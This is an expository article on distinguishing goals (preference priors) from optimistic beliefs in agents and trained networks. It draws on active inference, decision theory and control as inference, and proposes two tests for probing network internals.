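# Telling goals from optimistic beliefs inside trained networks

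## What are preference priors and optimistic beliefs?

Active inference is a theory of perception and action from theoretical neuroscience, developed chiefly by Karl Friston of University College London. In this theory, an agent constantly predicts what it will sense next. When a prediction doesn't match what it senses, the agent can revise the prediction (perception) or change the world to make the prediction true (action). *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, by Yon, Heyes and Press, illustrates action with the example of reaching for a mug. The brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug. This prediction is false, and reflexes in the arm remove the error by moving the hand there.

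The theory also represents goals as probabilities. Where an economist would assign utilities to outcomes, a modeller gives a high probability to outcomes the agent wants and a low one to outcomes it wants to avoid. In *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019), the probability of an outcome is proportional to the exponential of its utility. If food is worth 2 units to a hungry rat and an empty dish is worth 0, food gets a probability of e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the empty dish gets the remaining 0.12. A goal written as a probability distribution in this way is called a preference prior, "prior" because the agent has it before any evidence comes in.

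The number 0.88 also looks like a forecast. Imagine another rat that expects to find food in the dish 88 times in 100, although the dish is usually empty. That rat has an optimistic belief, a forecast that gives good outcomes more probability than the evidence supports. It should lower its forecast after finding the dish empty enough times. The rat with the preference prior may already know that the dish is usually empty and simply want food. It has no error to correct, so it would look for food elsewhere. An investigator who found 0.88 stored against "food" in either animal could not tell from the number alone whether it was a preference prior or an optimistic belief. The same difficulty arises with artificial neural networks, because their internal quantities are not labeled.

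### The agent's model of its world

An active inference agent uses a generative model, which assigns probabilities to combinations of states, actions and observations. The model is called "generative" because it can produce simulated experience by drawing a state, then something the agent might observe in that state, then an action, then the next state. In the simplest simulations, the model is a set of tables, each known by a letter. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, use a small maze to show what each table does. A simulated rat starts in the centre. Either the left or the right arm probably contains a reward, but the rat does not know which. A cue at another location indicates which arm is the likely one.

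- A gives the probability of each observation in each state. In the maze, the correct arm yields the reward with probability 0.9, and the cue always matches the correct arm.
- B gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, with one table per action. In the maze, B includes the awkward fact that a rat that enters either arm cannot leave it again.
- C gives the preferred outcomes. The rat's C ranks the reward above seeing a cue, and a cue above finding nothing.

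The agent compares plans by a score called expected free energy, which favours plans that should lead to preferred outcomes or yield information. So the simulated rat visits the cue first, though the cue is worth little in itself, and then goes to the arm the cue indicates.

A and B are beliefs in the everyday sense, since they describe how the world works and experience can correct them. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) treats them as learned approximations of how the environment actually works. Its agents learn from experience how each action moves them around a small grid world, while the researchers supply the preferences separately.

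Some of the confusion about whether C is really part of the generative model comes from notation. Authors often write P(o), the probability of an observation, both for the agent's preferences and for how likely the model makes that observation overall. Parr and Friston equated the two in one passage. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues object that they are different distributions, because a model of how the world produces observations already implies a probability for each one, and the preferences are a second set of probabilities over the same outcomes. They therefore distinguish a forecast distribution, which predicts the future from the agent's best beliefs, from a target distribution, which encodes what the agent wants to reach. In their terms, a preference prior is a target distribution, whereas an optimistic belief is an error in the forecast.

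### Two theories under one name

Predictive processing is a family of theories on which the mind works throughout by making predictions and correcting errors in them. Philosophers have argued for years over whether these theories leave any room for desires. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum argue that the dispute confuses two theories that give quite different explanations of why an agent acts.

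Both are attempts to solve the dark room problem. If an agent cares only about avoiding prediction errors, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in the room will ever surprise it, but animals don't do this.

Junker and colleagues call one of the two theories optimistic predictive processing. It solves the problem with stubborn expectations. The agent predicts a full stomach. As it sits in the dark and grows hungry, the prediction error grows, and the agent can remove it only by leaving to eat. For this to work, the agent must keep that expectation despite the evidence against it, and must also keep expecting an environment where food is available, even when the actual environment is cold and bare. In an early simulation from 2009, which Junker and colleagues describe, Friston and his co-authors first showed an agent the correct sequence of movements without letting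 it intervene. They then gave it control, and it made the world match what it had learned to expect.

Preference predictive processing, which Junker and colleagues trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, uses the preferences in table C to choose between plans. An agent that prefers the taste of coffee works out what each available plan would lead to, compares the results with C, and favours the plan that involves pouring a cup. It does not have to predict that coffee is coming. A chess player does something similar when she chooses a move because she likes the position it should produce.

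To show that C behaves like a desire, Junker and colleagues describe an agent whose C marks seeing red as preferred and seeing blue as undesirable. The agent doesn't know at first which parts of its world are red and which are blue, and as it explores, it sees only blue. Suppose, with numbers that are not theirs, that C assigns 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, and that the agent starts with even odds, as if it had already seen each colour once. After 98 blue observations, its tally is 99 blue to 1 red, so it predicts blue with probability 0.99. C still assigns 0.9 to red, so the agent would still rather see red even though it correctly believes that it lives in a blue world.

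At that point the preference has no visible effect, because every plan leads to blue and C scores them all equally. But the agent still has the preference, and if it learned of a door with a red room behind it, plans that went through the door would immediately score better than the rest. Another agent might instead be driven by an expectation of red that changes little with evidence. If the expectation is fixed enough, the agent keeps forecasting red through all 98 blue observations and is wrong about its surroundings. If the observations do correct the expectation, the agent's forecast becomes accurate and it loses its drive towards red.

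Junker and colleagues argue that preferences differ from everyday beliefs in more than name, even though Friston and his co-authors often call preferences "prior beliefs". In this technical usage, a belief is any probability distribution over states. Whether a given distribution works like an everyday belief depends on what the rest of the system does with it. C works like a desire, because the agent uses it as a benchmark for choosing plans and does not revise it by the rules that govern A and B.

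Finding that a system stores its preferences separately would not be enough to show that it has goals, because one would also have to know what changes those preferences. Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn their preferences from the outcomes they manage to reach. Junker and colleagues criticize learning rules of this kind with a story about a village that has one restaurant. A visitor orders at random and keeps a tally, notices that spaghetti has come up slightly more often than the other dishes, and begins to order more of it, which adds to the tally. Eventually the visitor concludes that it enjoys spaghetti, and eats nothing else. In simulations that Junker and colleagues cite, an agent that ran into obstacles more often than it reached the goal learned to seek out the obstacles. If the same evidence revises preferences and expectations by the same rule, the two converge, and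 the agent in the blue world would come to prefer blue.

Even where the updating rules are separate, an agent's preferences can affect its beliefs through its behaviour. Torresan and colleagues compared four agents with differently specified preferences. Giving an agent intermediate goals on the way to its final one produced the best overall performance, but the agent also explored less and learned less about how its actions changed the environment. This isn't optimism, because the goals affected what the agent learned by changing which parts of the world it observed.

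### Can one prediction do both jobs?

Yon and colleagues have a more direct argument against merging the two kinds of state. It turns on precision, the weight given to a prediction or to evidence when the two conflict. In the simplest case an agent's estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = w × prediction + (1 − w) × evidence

Here w is the prediction's share of the total precision. The evidence gets the remaining share, 1 − w, so increasing w reduces the weight on the evidence.

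In the hand and mug example, suppose the hand is at 0 cm and the mug is 40 cm away. With w at 0.9, the brain estimates that the hand is at 36 cm. Weighting the prediction this heavily makes it strong enough to drive the arm, but it also makes the brain badly wrong about where the arm is. With w at 0.1, the estimate is 4 cm, which is nearly right, but the prediction provides little drive. No value of w gives both a strong drive and an accurate estimate. Yon and colleagues conclude that a prediction cannot act as a desire and as an evidence-sensitive belief at the same time.

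To explain movement, active inference theorists assume that an agent turns down the signals from its own limbs while it acts. Yon and colleagues think this fits badly with experiments on reaching, in which people watch their own movements and correct them mid-course when something disturbs the hand. They also point to addiction, where people can feel a strong compulsion to take a drug they expect to be unrewarding, and to obsessive-compulsive disorder, where people feel urges to perform actions they believe have no effect. A theory with only one kind of state has trouble describing either condition.

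The argument applies only where a single state has to serve as both belief and desire, as Yon and colleagues acknowledge. They allow that some levels of the brain may not separate the two, and that models with distinct predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the separation. A predictor could also avoid the problem in the hand-and-mug case by making optimistic predictions only about the future, since "my hand is at my side" does not contradict "my hand will be on the mug in a second", but its forecasts would then be biased.

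### The case for a single kind of state

Friston and the philosopher Andy Clark have defended the opposite view. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), Clark argues that desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape an agent's predictions, and that some of those predictions become positioned to cause actions. A single construct then plays the role of both belief and desire.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark explain how some predictions could come to work as goals. Expectations about the body's basic needs have high precision from the start. Habits gain precision through repetition, and people also take over expectations from parents and peers. The relative precision of these expectations can change. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives an ideological expectation more precision than the signals from an empty stomach. When an expectation isn't met, an agent may act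 or change its mind, depending on how confident it is that its actions can attain the expected state. Agents learn this confidence too. In the paper's example, a child sees herself as a maths whiz, and this idea works as a goal while she holds on to it. When she finds out that she is not that good at maths, she revises the idea, which goes from being goal-like to belief-like. On this view, direction of fit (the idea that beliefs should change to match the world, while desires call for the world to change to match them) is "a constant negotiation".

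The theory is appealing because it might explain where goals come from. If we explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, we tend to say that people give to charity because they want to be charitable, which explains little. Van de Cruys and colleagues hope to derive such desires from an organism's make-up and history of learning. They also hold that action requires some optimism, and they cite human optimism bias as support. Parr and Friston give the example that unless we believed we would end up eating dinner, we would have no reason to shop for the ingredients.

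The dinner example is weaker than it looks. A shopper has to believe that dinner will follow if she shops, which is an ordinary belief about the effects of an action and belongs in table B. She does not need to be confident beforehand that she will have dinner. Someone who thinks she will probably get home too late to cook may still have good reason to buy the food.

Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, raise two further objections. First, "optimistic" already presupposes desire, because an optimistic prediction is a prediction that what one wants will happen. An ascetic's optimistic prediction might be a day of solitary meditation, and someone else's a feast with friends. Second, people often make predictions that they hope will turn out false. Someone who knows herself well might predict that she will drink too much on a night out, so she brings less cash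 and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If predictions drove action simply by being strong, hers ought to make her drink more. Similarly, people who foresee a stock-market crash don't feel moved to cause one.

Van de Cruys and colleagues have a reply, since they assign a special role to precise predictions about the body's own position and movement. These predictions engage the muscles directly, while a forecast about the stock market does not. But on that reply, a prediction is a goal because of its role in selecting and producing actions, not because of its confidence, and critics of the single-state view would agree.

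In the 2020 letter with Van de Cruys and Clark, Friston denied any essential difference between goals and predictions. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argued that the theory is compatible with ordinary talk of beliefs, desires and intentions. But Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), with Friston as a co-author, go further in *Active Inference* and write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire. An agent's estimate of the hidden state of the world serves as its belief, and its preferences over observations serve as its desire. It can believe that it is in one state while wanting an outcome that has not happened. Some of the difference between the letter and the 2026 paper comes from the models they have in mind, since Wilson and colleagues describe agents with a separate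 set of preferences, a version that Junker and colleagues had already called Humean, after the philosopher David Hume.

### Two tests

If the difference lies in what a state does, we can look for it by experiment. Parr and Friston built the maze rat in two ways. In the first version, preferences affect the rat only through its choice of plan. In the second, preferences are part of the model and pull the rat's expectations about the future towards good outcomes. The two rats behave almost identically, going to the cue and then to the reward, but their forecasts at the start differ. The first rat expects to go to the cue and stay there, while the second expects to finish in one of the arms that might hold the reward.

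A forecast's tilt is how far it shifts towards an outcome because the outcome is good. Its unit is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that something happens and the probability that it does not. If the evidence supports 50 per cent and the agent's hopes raise its forecast to 73 per cent, the tilt is about 1. An action-fixed forecast is the probability that an agent gives an outcome when someone else sets its action.

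In the controllability test, an investigator sets the agent's action from outside and compares the agent's forecast given that action with what the evidence supports. A goal should not bias this forecast, because it works only through the agent's choices. An optimistic belief should bias it, as well as forecasts of events the agent cannot influence.

In the update-resistance test, the investigator gives the agent evidence against the content of the state and checks whether the state weakens. An optimistic belief should weaken as the evidence comes in, while a goal should persist, as the preference for red does in the blue world.

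The two tests can give conflicting results, as examples from the theories above suggest. A stubborn expectation of a full stomach survives contrary evidence, as a goal would, but distorts forecasts like a biased belief. The spaghetti-eater's preference might affect only the choice of dish, which is typical of a goal, and still change with every meal the eater observes, as a belief would. Neither state fits comfortably under "goal" or "optimistic belief", so an investigator would want both results before giving a state either name.

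The tests on artificial neural networks use a few terms from machine learning. A reward is a number that scores a network's behaviour, and training adjusts the network to increase it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, although in active inference the word means a planned sequence of actions. Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, usually with human feedback or rewards. A network's internal activity consists of the numbers it computes between its input and output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from that activity. Steering means adding or removing activity along a chosen direction to see how the network's behaviour changes.

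## Why is behaviour alone not enough to tell them apart?

Suppose a woman is choosing between bets that pay out in taxi rides depending on tomorrow's weather. She thinks the probability of rain is 1/2, and a ride is worth twice as much to her in the rain as on a dry day. To score a bet, she multiplies the probability of each kind of weather by the value of the rides she would win in it. A ride in the rain gets a weight of 1/2 × 2 = 1, and a ride on a dry day gets 1/2 × 1 = 1/2.

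Her neighbour enjoys a ride equally in any weather but thinks rain has a probability of 2/3, so his weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Both give rain twice the weight of dry weather, so they will make the same choice from any set of bets. If they can have either three rides if it rains or five if it stays dry, she compares 3 with 2.5, he compares 2 with 1.67, and both bet on rain. If the evidence supports even odds, her forecast is accurate and his is off by 0.69 in log-odds, but their bets would not show whose forecast is mistaken, however many they made.

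The number 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, since she values rides twice as much in the rain. Her choice depends on probability multiplied by value, so their logarithms add. For any shift in a forecast, there is therefore a change in value that would lead to the same bets.

### The general result

Economists say that a person has state-dependent utility when the value of a prize depends on the state of the world in which she receives it. Her score for a bet is then

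score = sum over states s of p(s) × u(s, prize received in s)

where p(s) is her probability for the state and u is the value of the prize there. An observer can replace p with almost any other set of probabilities q, as long as q gives some probability to every state that p does. Multiplying the values in each state by p(s)/q(s) then cancels the change, and every bet keeps its score. In the taxi example, an observer could even suppose that the woman is 90 per cent sure of rain, provided that a ride in the rain is worth only 2/9 as much to her as a ride on a dry day.

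Leonard Savage's theory from the 1950s derives a person's probabilities from her bets, but it assumes that a given prize is worth the same to her in every state of the world. That assumption can fail even for money, since a farmer may need money more in a drought. Dreze and Rustichini explain in a survey that, without this assumption, observable choices do not identify probabilities in "games against nature", where the person cannot influence the events she bets on.

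One way to separate values from beliefs is to ask about imaginary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those she would have if the states had stipulated probabilities. In the taxi example, we would ask both people how they would bet if rain had a probability of exactly 1/2. The woman would still weight rain 2 to 1, so that whole ratio must come from what rides are worth to her. Her neighbour would switch to 1 to 1, so his original ratio must come from his forecast.

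*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the method's stipulated probability is arbitrary, and that the axioms do not guarantee that the belief derived from it is unique. A rival system by Karni and Schmeidler guarantees uniqueness. In the version presented in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person also ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize, such as "rain and a taxi ride" against "dry weather and no ride". Within any one state, these rankings must agree with her rankings of ordinary bets. Together, the two sets of rankings determine her probabilities.

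Both methods need a record of what the person did and her answers about situations she isn't in. An observer also has to trust that her values stay the same when she imagines those situations.

### Explaining any behaviour by a prior

Active inference theorists treat this flexibility as a strength, and they often cite the complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s. It concerns rules for making decisions under uncertainty. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is the best possible rule for someone with a suitable prior, or a limit of such rules.

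Writers on active inference usually state this more loosely, saying that for any choices and any way of scoring outcomes, some set of prior beliefs makes the choices optimal. This idea has been especially attractive in psychiatry, where a modeller can describe a patient's puzzling behaviour as sound inference from unusual priors and then try to identify those priors.

The loose version is too strong, because some choices can't be justified by any belief. If a man who wants money accepts a bet that loses money in both rain and dry weather, no belief about the weather makes this his best choice. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that some prior would rationalise the behaviour, but not that the agent has that prior. Scoring the outcomes differently would usually require a different prior. A modeller who fixes the scoring in advance will therefore attribute whatever the scoring doesn't explain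 to belief. In the taxi example, someone who assumed that all rides are equally valuable would wrongly conclude that the woman overestimates the chance of rain.

### Agents that make mistakes

The agents so far have been rational, in that they combine their beliefs and values correctly. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a paper about inverse reinforcement learning. This family of methods infers a reward function from behaviour, and researchers have since applied it to networks' internal activity too.

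Armstrong and Mindermann split an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of what happens, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's biases, including any optimism. An observer sees only the policy and must infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and overestimate his chance of winning. He could also know the odds and enjoy playing. He could even hate buying tickets but have a planning process that always picks the option he likes least. Or he could have no preferences, and a planning process that makes him buy tickets regardless. All four descriptions predict the same purchases.

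Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description does not help, at least when simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that implements the description. Given a program for the policy, it takes very little extra code to write a perfectly rational planner and a reward function that rewards the agent for doing exactly what the policy does. It takes only slightly more to reverse both, so that the planner minimises the negated reward, and the description with no preferences is about as short. These degenerate descriptions are therefore close to the simplest possible. The sensible description, with realistic desires and biases, has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it will probably be longer.

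They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these cannot be learned from any amount of behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For instance, we take the man's disappointment when he loses as a sign that he wanted to win. It is much less clear which assumptions would be reasonable for a neural network.

The result assumes that the observer knows nothing about how the agent works inside. An observer who looked inside the lottery player and found a stored estimate of his chance of winning would have a reason to prefer some descriptions to others, regardless of program length.

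### Two simulated ways to stay alive

A simulation of a foraging animal shows how different internal changes can serve the same purpose. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built an active inference agent that has to manage its food, water and oxygen levels on a grid of 36 squares. Food and water drop with every step. Drinking means going underwater, which uses up oxygen, and the agent dies if any of the three levels falls too low. It has to infer these levels from noisy bodily signals.

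The agent had two ways of dealing with an urgent need. The first changed the precision of its bodily signals. Each signal is normally correct with probability 0.65, but this change raised the probability to 0.9 for the most urgent need's signal and lowered it to 0.525 for the other two. The second left the signals alone and changed the agent's preferences, so that water became more attractive as the agent got thirstier and food as it got hungrier.

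On the original eleven grid layouts, the unmodified agent survived for an average of 56 per cent of a 120-step episode. Sharper signals raised this to 83 per cent, altered preferences to 67 per cent, and both together to 94 per cent. The gain from altered preferences alone was uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 27. On 72 further layouts, each change improved survival on average, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects.

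Grimbly and colleagues conclude that survival alone cannot be used to identify the mechanism at work, because both mechanisms "can produce the same survival". However, their averages for the two mechanisms differed, and they did not try to match them or formally test whether the models could be distinguished by behaviour. They also recorded only a few features of behaviour, and a full record of the agent's movements might have been enough to tell the two apart.

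In one variant, the body's signals stayed as noisy as before, but the agent treated the signal for its most urgent need as more reliable than it was. This false belief about its own senses raised survival by 33 percentage points on six of the original layouts. An observer who saw only the improvement might reasonably have attributed it to a stronger desire for food and water.

Measurements inside the agent were more informative. On the original layouts, sharper signals made the agent more certain of its bodily state, while altered preferences kept its most endangered need about 5 per cent of the range further from the fatal limit. With altered preferences, the agent also experienced fewer bodily states, and it learned slightly more about those states but less about its body overall. The effects were not perfectly separate on the further layouts, where altered preferences made the agent less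 certain of its bodily state and sharper signals slightly reduced its distance from the limit.

### Changing the conditions

Behaviour becomes more informative when an experimenter changes the situation and watches how someone adapts. *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers* (Sohn and Jazayeri, 2021) used this approach to study how people learn. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. The metamers in this study are different pairs of a prior and a cost function (a rule that sets the penalty for each error) that call for the same behaviour.

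To see how such a pair works, imagine a task in which people hear two beeps and have to reproduce the interval between them. Suppose the intervals average 800 milliseconds and people score highest by matching each one exactly. Someone with noisy senses does best by combining her measurement with the average. If she weights the two equally and measures 900 milliseconds, she should respond with 850.

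Now suppose the intervals average 760 milliseconds, and the best score goes to responses 20 milliseconds longer than the true duration. After measuring 900, she should estimate 830 and add 20, which gives 850 again. The two changes cancel for every other measurement. As long as the arrangement stays the same, we cannot tell from her responses whether she has learned an average of 800 with an ordinary scoring rule or an average of 760 with a skewed one.

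Switching from one arrangement to the other can show whether she has learned the average and the scoring rule separately. If she has, she needs to revise both, and she may revise one sooner than the other. If she learns the new average first, she will respond with 830 for a while, and if she learns the new scoring rule first, with 870. Her responses should return to 850 once she has learned both. But if she has only learned by trial and error which response goes with which measurement, her old responses are still the best ones, so she has no reason to change them.

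Sohn and Jazayeri ran two experiments with switches of this kind, using tasks that researchers had traditionally explained with Bayesian theory, which says that people combine priors and costs. The results supported that explanation for interval timing but not for visuomotor rotation, a task in which a cursor moves at an angle to the movement of the hand.

The second result suggests that the question "belief or goal?" sometimes has no answer. A person who has learned only a habit has no separate prior that could be mistaken, even if a model with a prior predicts her responses perfectly. Training by reward might likewise give a neural network a good policy without a separate forecast of the outcome.

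Even when the separate parts exist, estimates of one depend on assumptions about the other. Researchers often assume a quadratic cost function, which penalizes errors in either direction equally and in proportion to their square. But *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs* reports that several studies have suggested other cost functions, including asymmetric ones, to explain systematic biases in people's responses. If someone undershoots a target because overshooting takes more effort, an analyst who assumes a symmetric cost function could mistake the attempt to save effort for a biased belief about where the target is.

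### Betting on events one can influence

The Belgian economist Jacques Drèze found a way to separate agents' beliefs from their values using their actual choices, by making use of their ability to influence the events they bet on. Economists call this situation moral hazard. Most decision theorists try to exclude it, because a person's beliefs are harder to measure when she can secretly affect the outcome of her own bet.

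Suppose a gardener bets on whether a plant will flower. She thinks it has a 2/3 chance of flowering if she tends it and a 1/3 chance if she neglects it. An observer can't see which she does. She tends the plant if her ticket pays when it flowers and neglects it if her ticket pays when it doesn't, so either ticket has a 2/3 chance of paying.

Suppose a coin toss will decide which of the two tickets she gets. She would rather see the toss now than after the plant has flowered or failed, because she can act on the result. An early toss gives her a 2/3 chance of winning, while a late one gives her a 1/2 chance whatever she does to the plant. Someone with no influence over the plant would not care when the toss took place. Drèze's theory allows for this preference, whereas standard theories require indifference.

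The observer could infer two pairs of weights for "flowers" and "fails" from the gardener's choices among many different tickets: 2/3 and 1/3 when she tends the plant, and 1/3 and 2/3 when she neglects it. He can no longer explain these weights by assuming that she values the prize differently in the two states. Suppose he guesses that the prize is worth twice as much to her if the plant flowers. He must then halve the first weight in each pair to recover her probabilities, which leaves 1/3 and 1/3 for tending, and 1/6 and 2/3 for neglect. These pairs add up to 2/3 and 5/6. Probabilities must add up to 1, and no single rescaling of her values can bring both totals to 1, so the guess is wrong. Any other unequal valuation fails in the same way, so the prize must be worth the same to her in both states, and the original weights are her probabilities.

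The taxi example had only one pair of weights, which could always be rescaled to add up to 1. The second pair removes that freedom. In the general theorem that Dreze and Rustichini present, the agent's hidden strategies can bring about a set of probability distributions, and for each bet she behaves as if she picked the best of them.

The method works only if the gardener chooses the best strategy for each ticket. In this simple version, tending must take no effort or money, and she must care only about whether the plant flowers and what she wins, not how she treated the plant. When there are more than two possible outcomes, she needs enough influence to shift probability between all of them. If she can affect the plant but not the weather, we may learn from her choices what she believes about the plant, but we can't separate her forecast of rain from her feelings about it.

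The observer also has to know whether the bettor can influence events. Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, analysed a simple case and found that the bets of someone who can influence events can be consistent with Savage's theory. Bets that fit the theory therefore don't prove that the bettor has no influence.

Drèze's result anticipates the controllability test, which also relies on the difference between events an agent can and cannot influence. But the result recovers only what the gardener believes about her influence. Even if tending makes no difference to the plant, her choices will still yield 2/3 and 1/3, and the observer would need to grow some plants himself to discover that she is too optimistic.

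### Setting the payoffs from outside

With a language model, a network trained to predict text, an experimenter can specify the payoffs. If a model follows them, its own values should not affect the decision, and its choices should reveal its degree of belief. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tried this with nine models, using 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result.

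Each model received 16 questions about every case. Three asked how likely the event was, and one of these required a numerical probability. The other 13 asked for decisions, and 12 of those came in matched sets. One version of the kidney question told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another penalised missing a sick patient four times as heavily as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that gained four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Someone who maximises expected points should answer yes to all three when the probability of disease is 20 per cent or above.

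Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number per case, z, that could account for all 16 answers. They interpret z as the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they assume

log-odds of choosing yes = α + β × log-odds of z

with β positive, so that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. Each kind of question has its own α and β, and together these give the threshold, the value of z at which the model is equally likely to choose yes or no.

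This worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder could infer z from the probability questions and use it to predict the decisions, or do the reverse. The predictions ordered between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They remained accurate for question styles and domains that were not used to fit the formula. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one barely improved them. In the best models, the numerical probability alone provided over 90 per cent of the predictive performance. Weaker models were less coherent, and often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the decision was a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, in which case the difference would come from the models' values.

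A model's degree of belief also depended on its reasoning. When two of the models each reasoned about the same case several times, differences in the reasoning they wrote first accounted for about half of the variation in their reported probabilities. An investigator comparing a forecast with a decision would do best to take both from the same run.

This is good evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief across many decisions. But it resolves the trade-off only if we assume that the models act on the payoffs they are given. Suppose a model reports a 10 per cent chance of kidney disease and screens the patient anyway, although its instructions set the threshold at 20 per cent. It may care more about missed illness than its instructions imply, and treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless screening instead of four times. Or it may believe the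 chance is 20 per cent and understate it when asked. Smolin and Wilder anchor the scale of z to the reported probability, so any gap between report and decision appears as a shifted threshold, and the method will favour the first explanation.

The anchoring also means that any bias in the reports carries over to z. If wishful thinking led a model to overstate a probability and to decide accordingly, its reports and decisions would be perfectly consistent. Smolin and Wilder did use the true outcomes to check whether a model's decisions contained information about the truth that z had missed, and they found very little for capable models. But raising every z by the same amount in log-odds would not change that result, since z would still rank the cases in the same order. Finding such a bias requires comparing the forecasts with how often the events actually happen.

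## Why should a goal tilt only what the agent can control?

Comparing an agent's forecasts with what happens is useful only if we know which forecasts a goal should not change. We can work this out from control as inference, a machine learning method that treats choosing an action as calculating probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) describes two versions. In one, wanting an outcome also makes the agent expect it more, whichever action it takes, while in the other, wanting the outcome changes only which action the agent chooses.

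### Treating success as evidence

We usually reason from evidence to its causes, as when we see a wet pavement and conclude that it rained. In control as inference, an agent reasons the same way about the future. It supposes that things will go well and works out which actions would probably have led to that outcome.

To do this, Levine adds a variable to the agent's model at each time step, which marks the step as "optimal" or not. Its probability depends on the reward r for the state s and the action a:

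P(optimal | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. This restriction is mild, because subtracting the same constant from every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses the formula in reverse, treating a reward as the logarithm of the probability that some event has occurred. The designer of a cleaning robot could then choose the event "the room is clean" instead of inventing a score.

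Suppose an agent can pull a lever or leave it alone. A good outcome has probability 0.8 if it pulls and 0.2 if it doesn't. Before the agent takes its goal into account, both actions are equally likely. The good outcome has a weight of 3 and the bad one a weight of 1, so the good outcome's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. After we subtract a constant from both rewards, a good outcome counts as optimal with probability 1 and a bad one with probability 1/3.

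In a hypothetical set of 300 trials, the agent pulls the lever in 150, with 120 successes and 30 failures, and leaves it alone in the other 150, with 30 successes and 120 failures. To condition on "optimal", we keep every success and a third of the failures. That leaves 120 successes and 10 failures with a pull, and 30 successes and 40 failures without one.

The agent pulls in 130 of the remaining 200 trials, so its policy is to pull 65 per cent of the time, which is the sensible effect of a goal. But we have also thrown out most of the failures that followed a pull, and 120 of the 130 remaining pulls succeed. The agent therefore expects a pull to work with probability 0.923, although the true figure is 0.8. Conditioning on success has changed its beliefs about the lever as well as its choice of action. If we had kept no failures, the agent would pull 80 per cent of the time and be certain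 of success whether or not it pulled, roughly like an agent that acts on the assumption that it will reach a target score.

The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule. Let V(s′) be the logarithm of the probability that everything from the next state s′ onwards is optimal. Then

P(s′ | s, a, optimal) is proportional to P(s′ | s, a) × exp(V(s′))

The log-odds between two possible outcomes therefore shift by the difference in their values. In the lever example, this is a tilt of ln 3, or about 1.10, whether or not the agent pulls.

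### Two ways to value an action

Over several steps, an agent has to judge an action partly by where it leads. Levine writes Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s) for the value of being in s before choosing. With equally likely actions at the start, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). Exact conditioning gives this rule for updating Q:

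Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

Here E is the average over the states that the action might lead to. The standard rule in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, averages the values themselves:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

In the lever example, suppose all the reward depends on the outcome, with success worth 1.10 and failure worth 0. The first rule gives 0.956 for pulling the lever and 0.336 for leaving it alone, while the second gives 0.879 and 0.220. The first rule never gives a lower value than the second, and gives a higher one whenever an action's possible outcomes differ in value.

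The gap between the two rules can be very large. Suppose an agent can take a sure option worth 1, or a gamble worth 4 with probability 0.1 and −10 with probability 0.9. The gamble is worth −8.6 on average, but the first rule values it at about 1.70 because the exponential gives almost all the weight to the good outcome. An agent using this rule gambles about two-thirds of the time and is almost certain that it will win. Under the second rule, it would gamble about seven times in 100,000. Levine calls the first rule optimistic and warns that it can lead to disastrous choices, since one very good outcome can outweigh others that are much more likely.

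### Freezing the dynamics

An environment's dynamics are the probabilities that one state follows another, given the agent's action. They correspond to table B in an active inference model. Exact conditioning revises both the agent's policy and its beliefs about the dynamics. Levine instead keeps the agent's beliefs about the dynamics and the starting state fixed, so that only the policy can change.

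Levine next looks for the policy that brings the agent's predicted future as close as possible to the future that exact conditioning would give. He measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Because the dynamics are the same in both expressions, they cancel, and the problem reduces to maximising

expected reward + entropy of the policy

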